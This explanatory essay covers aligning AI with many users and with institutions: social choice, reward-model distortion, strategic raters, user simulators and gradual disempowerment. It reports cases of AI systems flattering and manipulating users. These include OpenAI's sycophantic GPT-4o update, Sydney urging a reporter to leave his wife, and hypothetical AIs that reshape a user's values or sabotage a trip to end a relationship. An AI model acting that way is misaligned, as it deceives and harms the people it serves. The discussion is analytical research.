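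Comparisons generally don't contain enough information to find the average. In the 100-user example with b = 1, A got about 40% of the votes. It would get the same share if 40 users preferred A by 10 points and 60 preferred B by about 5.6, but then A would have the higher total. More comparisons of the same kind couldn't distinguish the two populations.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that a hidden factor affects people's judgements. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion used for each pair. They then checked how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

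| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. The improvement came from scoring each response near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. This caution could backfire in the grant example, since the grant is what students disagree about. A designer still has to look at why people disagree before deciding how to respond.

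Asking each person more than one question can also help show how preferences differ across a population. If votes split evenly between two answers, everyone might be indifferent, or two equal camps might have strong opposing preferences. If the designer asks each person the same question twice and their mistakes are independent, indifferent people will change their answer half the time and committed people rarely will. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, but one is not.

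### What social choice theory adds

*Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its researchers state the properties they want from an aggregation rule, called *axioms*, and prove which rules have them. The rules can give very different results even in the 100-user example:

| Rule | How often users get A | Total value |
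|---|---|---|
| Maximise total value | Never | 450 |
| Follow the majority's favourite | Always | 55 |
| Follow a randomly chosen user's favourite | 55% of the time | 233 on average |
| Do the best for whichever group gets less | 91% of the time | 91 on average |
| Give each group its own favourite | 55% of users | 505 |

The fourth rule mostly gives people A because the 55 people can each get at most one point. Choosing between these rules is a moral decision that can't be settled by collecting more data.

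No rule can satisfy certain combinations of axioms. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two theorems of this kind to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow's theorem covers rules that rank three or more options using only people's rankings. If such a rule works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options using only how people rank those two, it must always copy the same person's ranking. The Borda count avoids this by violating the last condition, which is why green could affect the contest between red and blue. Amartya Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people each the final say over a choice of their own.

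A group can also have preferences that no reward function represents. Suppose equal thirds of the users rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain in large problems when nothing restricts what people prefer. However, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that one answer may still beat every other answer even when there is a cycle among the rest.

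*Nash learning from human feedback* deals with cycles by choosing answers at random. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. For the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, it always gives that one, so the 45 users who care a lot about B still don't get it when everyone votes for their favourite.

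*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues explain its finding that a trained model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the model can get a unanimous comparison wrong if a larger number of other comparisons pull the weights the other way. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the 2024 paper adapts an existing voting rule to guarantee that the model follows unanimous preferences.

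### How much average welfare RLHF can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly training on comparisons can serve the average user. They divide the best achievable average value by the average value the trained model delivers, and call the worst case of this ratio *distortion*. In the 100-user example, always giving A produces a ratio of 450/55, or about 8.2.

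Their results assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, that every user is noisily rational with the same b, and that there are unlimited comparisons. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

This is about 1.08 at b = 1 and 5 at b = 10. As with a single person, more consistent choices reveal less about strength of feeling, so the guarantee gets worse.

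Nash learning achieves this minimum. When b is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high. Gölz and colleagues found that it can grow exponentially with b when developers also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as they usually do.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues later traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gave before RLHF. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. So a developer who uses RLHF for a diverse population should collect comparisons of the model's own answers. But at b = 10, even the best method can guarantee only a fifth of the achievable average value.

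These limits apply when everyone gets the same mix of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the AI give different answers to different groups, which may overlap. Its method matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the AI is free to give it, the loss for that group almost disappears. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

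The test used comparisons simulated from the ratings. The method also requires knowing the groups in advance and recognising who belongs to them, and groups unrelated to what people want don't help. In the grant example, though, a chatbot given a student's family income could tell the right students about the grant without bothering the rest. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to individuals can also narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views.

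### When people misreport what they want

People who know that their ratings will train an AI may exaggerate. In the colour example, blue's three supporters see red win. If two of them falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's count falls from seven to five and blue wins with six.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method for combining diverse raters. The rater only has to claim to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. Under a *strategyproof* method, nobody gains by misreporting, but in the worst case any such method for k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best total value.

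One compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. If five raters give politeness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. This method is approximately strategyproof if the AI can vary each feature independently and each rater's comparisons cover enough different behaviour.

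*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that two simpler rules are fully strategyproof if each person's values are a weighted sum of known features. One takes a separate vote on each question the AI will face, and the other follows a randomly chosen person. In the 100-user example, these are the second and third rules in the table, worth 55 and 233 points. Neither uses the fact that B's supporters care ten times as much, so nobody gains by claiming to care more than they do. The paper also shows how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, which would suit the grant example if people reported honestly.

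### One person as a group

A single person can have conflicting wants too. Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model in *The self-unalignment problem* has three components: parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and an aggregation mechanism that turns the parts' goals into actions. An AI could align with any of three things, and each option can go wrong.

An AI could align with the output, meaning what the person says or does. This neglects any part of the person that the mechanism producing the output ignores, and a capable AI might learn to change the parts to get more approval. If someone asks for help to be more productive, the AI could make them care less about friends, family and art. They would then do more work, as they asked, but they probably wouldn't be glad about it.

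The AI could instead work out what each part of a person wants and find a better compromise than the person's own. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, someone asks for a nice holiday destination for themselves and their partner. The AI concludes that this person would want to break up after years of reflection, so it books somewhere horrible to start an argument that could end the relationship. The AI may be right about the relationship, but it has overruled the person's own way of making decisions.

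The last option is for the AI to learn the whole system, including the parts, the world model and the mechanism. Kulveit and Hadshar think this happens by default when designers ignore the problem. They worry about what happens when the AI then reasons further on the person's behalf than the person could. Some values are harder to represent or compute than others, so the balance between the parts could change for reasons unrelated to what the person wanted.

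It can be hard to say whether an AI has served a person whose wants conflict. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a striking story, which Sydney gave him.

### Critch's theorem

If people, or parts of a person, disagree about facts as well as goals, the AI faces a further problem. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who agree in advance on how a shared machine will behave. They want a *Pareto optimal* policy, one that can't be improved for either of them without making it worse for the other. Critch proved that, after each observation, such a machine must act to maximise

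w₁ × P₁ × (Alice's expected value) + w₂ × P₂ × (Bob's expected value)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed at the start, and each person's expected value uses that person's own beliefs. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob would have given to everything the machine has observed so far. The machine therefore gives more and more priority to whoever predicts its observations better.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. The two can in effect make a bet, in which the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from sharing.

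Small differences in foresight compound. If Alice gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.5, her weight relative to his grows about sixfold after 10 observations and 9,000-fold after 50.

The bet looks good to both people only because they disagree about the tint. Whatever the camera shows, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while sharing gives them 40 in total. If Alice is right, Bob's expected payoff is only 3. Pareto optimality also doesn't make a policy fair, as Critch acknowledges, because a machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal too.

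Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem a partial solution but find it "somewhat cruel", because a part of someone could lose its influence just for predicting badly. For example, a part that wants safety and expects every flight to crash would soon have very little influence, although the wish to be safe is reasonable. If the parts have limited computing power, those with simple values also have an unfair advantage, because they can use more of it for prediction. However, Critch also shows that the weights stay fixed when everyone has the same beliefs, so the parts in Kulveit and Hadshar's own toy model, which share a world model, wouldn't lose influence this way.

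### Is a divided person really a group?

Some critics think a mind isn't much like a committee, and that "people have conflicting preferences" describes the same facts without imagining little agents. Kulveit and Hadshar partly agree, saying that only some parts of a mind are usefully thought of as agents. The parts are also hard to identify from behaviour. Someone who eats crisps every other evening might have two parts that take turns, or one set of wants and a lot of noise.

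The committee picture does explain some behaviour that a single reward function can't. *Why Subagents?* describes a system that keeps whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. A committee that makes only unanimous changes behaves this way if one member prefers pepperoni and another prefers mushroom. Someone who can't rank a career against a family could behave similarly.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part gains from joining a larger agent. They represent each part by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. When there are only two outcomes, two parts that disagree can't both gain. With three or more, they sometimes can, but for some sets of parts, no way of weighting the parts benefits them all. This suggests that designers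 can't count on finding a compromise that satisfies every part, though the theory is about neural networks and doesn't settle how human minds work.

### When one representative user is enough

Modelling many people as one is safe when they want the same thing and differ only in their mistakes, as with most questions that have a checkable answer. It is also fairly safe when tastes vary by about the same amount for every answer, since the pooled ranking then matches the average. It is dangerous when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, because the minority's votes may be the same whether a bad outcome would slightly annoy them or leave them unable to afford college.

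A designer can check whether pooling users' preferences does much harm by asking a sample of users how much each answer matters to them, then working out the best answer for each group that might differ. The sample should be people with little reason to exaggerate, such as users who know that their replies won't train the AI. If every group has the same best answer, pooling does little harm. If the groups differ and the AI can tell them apart, it can often give each group its own answer. But when a single decision applies to everyone, such as how to allocate donated kidneys, someone has to choose an aggregation rule openly and defend it to the people it disadvantages.

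The same check works for one person with conflicting wants. Modelling them with a single set of wants is good enough for a request that every part of them would endorse, such as fixing a typo. But if they ask an AI to help them work more, the AI should find out what they don't want to give up.

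## Modelling the organisations and rules around the user

Someone other than the user usually decides how an AI weighs the user's wants against each other, and a model containing only a user and an AI leaves that person out. Suppose a bank clerk asks an assistant to draft a letter to a customer who has missed a payment. The assistant's developer chose what to reward in training, and the bank wrote the instructions the assistant follows. A colleague in the legal department has to approve the letter, and a regulator limits what the bank can threaten in it. The clerk isn't allowed to ask for the customer's medical history, even if it would be useful. A perfect model of what the clerk wants would still leave out most of what makes the letter acceptable.

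### How a GPT-4o update went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI then described decisions that outsiders rarely see.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combines several reward signals with different weights, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The sycophantic update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

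An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. It wins whenever the main signal's weight is above 62.5%. Now suppose three changes each reduce that weight by seven percentage points. The honest reply still wins after any two of them, but all three reduce the weight to 59%, and the flattering reply wins even though users' tastes haven't changed.

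OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch, with mixed evidence:

| Evidence before the launch | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | These mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
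| Tests for sycophancy | The launch process had none |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But this work wasn't yet part of the launch process, and the expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

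The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

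OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone with a better model of the user, one that distinguished what users like now from what they would endorse later, could have predicted that thumbs-up ratings would favour flattery.

But no model of the user could have predicted the launch, which depended on how the company weighted its signals, which tests could block a release and how much its testers' doubts counted. A larger user trial would probably have made things worse, because more people would have said they liked the flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives neither the weights nor the trial results, so outsiders can't tell how much the new ratings contributed.

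### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

In the principal–agent problem, which assistance games borrowed from economics, the ideal solution is a *complete contract* between the employer (the principal) and the employee (the agent), which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. A reward function r(s, a) has the same form. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that real contracts are almost always incomplete, for reasons that also apply to reward functions. Drafters can't think of everything, further drafting costs too much, and some things that matter are impossible to measure or verify. Drafters also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat errors in reward functions as normal and largely unavoidable, and ask how to design well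 despite them.

Alignment researchers have borrowed a result about agents with several tasks from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between test preparation and creative work, and the value to students is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the teacher spends five hours on each, for a value of 25. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher spends nine hours on test preparation and one on creative work, for a value of 9. Paying more for what is easy to measure made the teaching worse, so the school should weaken or drop the bonus.

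The theory predicts the same problem whenever a developer strengthens a convenient signal. User ratings are easy to collect and the long-term value of advice is hard to measure, so the theory fits OpenAI's explanation well. But dropping the bonus works only because the teacher does some creative work without extra pay, whereas an AI needs something else in its training to favour the unmeasured task.

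Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is that AI systems should consult social norms outside their reward functions, as people do with norms outside their contracts. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its way. A worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because she knows that courts, employers and other people would hold her responsible for the damage. Social norms have in effect added a term to her contract. A developer can't just copy this term into the robot, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult such norms.

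The obvious criticism is that the robot, unlike the worker, has no job or reputation to lose. Knowing the norm isn't enough if nothing in the robot's training makes it comply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that an AI is meant to share its designer's goals, but point out that a conflict of interest still arises when its reward differs from what the designer wanted.

Contract theory also tends to assume that the principal is the right person to serve. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, questions this. On his definition, an alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI and either the AI's objective differs from the true one or the two sides have different information. He describes misalignment along three axes:

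- Objectives: how well the AI's formal objective captures what the principal wants.
- Information: how well people can observe and verify what the AI does.
- Principals: whose interests count, among developers, companies, users and others whom the AI affects.

LaCroix predicts that progress on one axis won't guarantee progress on the others, and that progress on all three will be harder with more general and widely used systems. Predictive policing shows how the axes interact. Biased arrest records are a poor proxy for crime and hide the problem from people who might correct it. The residents most affected by the system also have the least power to change it.

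The definition is too broad. People almost never have the same information as the AI they use, so almost any delegation qualifies. The axes also don't indicate how serious a problem is, and they work better as a checklist. In the GPT-4o case, the first two items would have prompted people to ask what thumbs-up ratings measured and whether the trial could detect flattery. The third would have prompted them to ask who else might suffer if a user acted on the model's encouragement.

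### Norms attached to roles

If an AI should serve several people, one answer is to add up what they want. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this. Suppose that the AI and every person maximise expected utility, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the AI's utility for an outcome x must have the form

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

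with a fixed weight for each person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this as a target for alignment, partly because people's values may not fit on a common scale. They would have each AI follow norms suited to its role, which the people concerned negotiate. An assistant would then do what is best for its user, but only among the actions that the norms for assistants permit.

The two approaches can disagree. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. If 1,000 readers would gain one point each and the author would lose 600, copying produces a net gain of 400 points, so an approach that adds up gains and losses would allow it. Under a norm that lets copyright holders refuse, the author could block the copying however many readers would gain.

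Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally like it. This implies that reward models should be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade off cost against comfort, but should generalise poorly to an assistant that helps someone across many parts of life.

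On this view, flattering users was wrong even if they enjoyed it, because a good assistant doesn't flatter people. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test that checked whether the model followed that norm, which shows that choosing good norms is not enough.

The main worry about this approach is that people won't agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, and that people who disagree can often use separate AI systems as long as these don't harm others. Where people don't actually agree, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This is the weakest part of their reply, because someone has to work out what those norms are, and in practice that will often be the developer.

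### Aligning AI and institutions together

A company can also give its AI the wrong norms because the company's own goals are wrong. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that even an AI that perfectly serves its operator can do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They propose aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time.

Their main example is how a person's values get lost inside a business. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the errors are independent. After three steps the correlation is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so revenue says fairly little about connection. (Edelman and colleagues don't give such figures, and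 they note that real institutions aren't neat hierarchies.)

They blame this partly on how AI systems and institutions represent values. A preference ordering doesn't show whether a choice was considered or came from an addiction, and a written principle such as "be fair" leaves too much open to interpretation. They want *thick models of value*, which are structured representations of why something matters to a person and how it connects to their other values. These models should separate lasting values from passing urges, represent values that people hold collectively, and guide decisions in new situations. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and has little interest in living as long as possible.

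If this approach is right, making AI better at serving its operators will worsen some social problems unless the operators' goals improve too. For example, a recommender could become better at keeping people scrolling. The prediction is plausible, but the remedy is largely untested. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A deeper problem is that a company may understand what its users value and still earn more by ignoring it. Better representations would make this easier to see, but changing it would take regulation, competition or different owners.

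### Simulating how norms change

These three approaches mostly treat people's norms as given, but widespread use of AI could change those norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this by simulating 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions for society as a whole and 20 for their own community. The values that best suit current conditions are also a point in this space, which drifts over time or jumps suddenly.

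At each step, four things move a person's values: small random changes, a pull towards the average of their neighbours, a pull towards the best position as they learn from experience, and a pull towards their assistant's picture of them. The assistant updates this picture gradually, so it always lags behind. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of the assistant's pull α and the speed of its updates λ. For a single person under steady drift, they derive

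lag = (α + λ) / (λ × rate of learning from experience)

in steps. They also let institutions change in response to what people value, which slows the drift itself. The table applies their formulas with a learning rate of 0.05 and institutions that respond at the same rate:

| Assistant | Person's lag behind conditions | Speed of social change |
|---|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0) | 20 steps | 1/2 |
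| Default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 40 steps | 1/3 |
| Strong pull, slow updates (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 120 steps | 1/7 |
| Strong pull, fast updates (α = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 40 steps | 1/3 |

The last column compares the speed with what it would be if institutions ignored people's values. A model of one user can produce the first effect but not the second, which Tomašev and colleagues call *double stagnation*. In double stagnation, assistants hold people back, people hold institutions back, and slower institutions give everyone less reason to change.

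Other results appear only when a model includes several people. Suppose two communities would do best with values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values pull every assistant towards 0. If the assistants then pull people as strongly as people learn from experience, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. Two assistants that learn from each other's output can converge on values that fit neither of their users. If the assistants of a few very well-connected people go out of date, the whole network falls behind much more than if the same happened to ordinary members.

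Social pressure can produce this kind of conformity without any AI. In the same example, if the developer has no influence and the communities influence each other as strongly as they learn, the communities end up at about +0.33 and −0.33.

The simulation's results depend on strong assumptions. Assistants slow people down because the equations make assistants pull users towards their earlier views. The model gives this pull no benefits, so the best amount is always as little as possible. It also gives everyone the same kind of assistant and treats keeping up with changing conditions as good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to old values could protect people if society started to abandon human rights. They present the model as a low-effort way to find questions for more realistic studies. One such question is whether real assistants pull people towards their earlier views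 at all, since a flattering assistant might instead adopt each new opinion as soon as its user does.

### Institutions that stop needing people

AI could make institutions less dependent on human work, which could change how they treat people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.

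If a government spends 10 on schools and gets 15 back in taxes from educated workers, it gains from funding schools whatever voters think. But if AI takes over most jobs and the return falls to 3, only pressure from voters gives the government a reason to keep funding schools. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people, but an automated army or bureaucracy might not refuse.

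The argument holds even if no AI seeks power, because each system could do what its owner asked while competition pushes companies and governments to replace people. People also don't have to get poorer at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well on investments or state payments but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, people can't secure basic necessities.

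One reply is that institutions check each other, so governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the rules, as tobacco companies did for decades.

A more fundamental reply is that people will notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed their course. He adds that fear of AI could have large effects before the technology does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. This makes a smooth decline less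 likely, but the alternative he describes includes major social conflict.

Jedlička somewhat understates how much Kulveit and colleagues say about resistance, since they discuss both protest and regulation and explain why each might fail. The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes, tax revolts and refused orders work because institutions need the people involved, so resistance is strongest early on, when the danger is least obvious. Jedlička's objection is a good one if people act while their work still matters, but if they wait until they have clearly lost influence, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that it will be hard to recover. Neither paper estimates how long people's work will continue to matter.

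### When institutions can be left out

Institutions matter least when the same person sets the task, uses the result and bears the consequences, as when someone uses an AI to sort their own holiday photos. A designer can also leave institutions out when studying a narrow question about individuals, such as whether people notice a certain kind of error, as long as nobody treats the answer as a forecast of what a company will release.

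An AI's designer can treat rules as a fixed part of the task if the rules are known and the AI can't affect them. For example, the designer of a tax program can treat this year's tax law as fixed. That assumption fails if so many people use the program to find the same loophole that the government closes it.

Leaving institutions out of the model is much riskier when a company trains an AI on user ratings or sells it to other businesses. To decide whom to include, a designer can list the people who control the AI's rewards, instructions and release, then imagine each of them making a different decision. If that would change how the AI treats the same user, those people belong in the model. For the GPT-4o update, they include at least whoever set the weights and whoever approved the launch.

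## Using language models in place of people

Watching people use an AI is the most direct way to learn how they respond to it, but this takes time and money. Many developers therefore use a *user simulator*, a program that plays the human user in training or testing. The program is usually a language model, and it may write the user's messages, rate the AI afterwards, or both.

Simulating people with language models can cost far less than hiring them. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to work with AI assistants on maths problems and documents. Each conversation took more than 20 minutes and cost about $5 to $7. Their best simulators held similar conversations for about ten cents each.

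Simulators also make tests easier to repeat, because the same simulated users can bring the same requests to every assistant. Real people vary a lot. In 34 cases, two people in Dou and colleagues' study worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 29 of those cases they rated the assistant differently.

Some tests would also be wrong to run on real people. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to encourage drug use, which was acceptable only because no real users took part.

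### How to build a simulator

The easiest method is to prompt an ordinary language model with a persona. When its prompt contained little more than the task, GPT-4o wrote messages to a maths tutor that averaged about 90 words, compared with about 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4o extract a profile from each real conversation, covering traits such as how thoroughly the person answered and how they gave feedback. Adding the profile to the prompt cut the average to about 24 words. This method still needs some real conversations to build the profiles from.

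Another option is to fine-tune a model on real conversations to write the user's side. The small model UserLM-8b is an example. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that assistants do substantially worse with such user models than with more cooperative simulators.

Researchers can also fine-tune a language model on data from psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) describes one trained on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. Its creators want to predict human behaviour in any domain and see the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour that proposes no mechanism behind it. Hausman's reply to Friedman suggests that the missing mechanism matters most to a designer whose AI will put people in new situations.

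### Replacing simulated customers with 451 people

The benchmark τ-bench tests AI agents that handle customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same but had 451 people in the United States play the customers. Three separate groups covered every task, so the researchers could also compare the groups with one another. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators playing the customers.

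They combined the results into a *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores out of 100:

- Communication style: for example, how long and how polite the messages are.
- Information pattern: how much detail the customer gives and how early.
- Clarification: how often the customer sounds unsure, asks questions or challenges the agent.
- Error reaction: how often the customer shows frustration, accuses the agent or changes plan.
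- Outcome calibration: whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people.
- Evaluation: how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

Each of the first four scores is an average over several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. The score for this measure is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. Averaging these two scores with those for six other measures gave GPT-4o 31.5 for communication style.

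Outcome calibration compares an agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with people, separately for easier and harder tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones with simulated customers, but on 80% and 50% with people. The overall success rate is 65% in both cases, but the average gap across the two groups of tasks is 10 percentage points, so the score is 90.

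| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| Outcome calibration | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| Evaluation | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 92.7 |

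DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and communication style accounts for much of the gap.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

The simulated customers tended to give too much information at once. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three messages, while the person took eight.

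They also pushed back too little. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to it, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip. Across all its messages, GPT-4o changed its plan or request more than twice as often as people did (19.1% against 8.4%).

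Zhou and colleagues found that an agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding on up to 77.8%. They call this an "easy mode" for the agent. A developer who tested only with simulators could release an agent that fails when a customer is vague or annoyed.

GPT-5.1 was also too generous when it rated the same conversations as people did. It scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-point scale, and its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task.

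The people in this study were only playing customers, so they may have been more patient than someone who really wants a refund. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which people had played their part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so it may have removed some realistic but awkward customers. The error-reaction score counts certain words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

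Zhou and colleagues' study can't detect errors that come from τ-bench's design, because the people in it had the same instructions as the simulated customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a τ-bench customer can't decide against the goal in its instructions. A real customer might give up or shop elsewhere.

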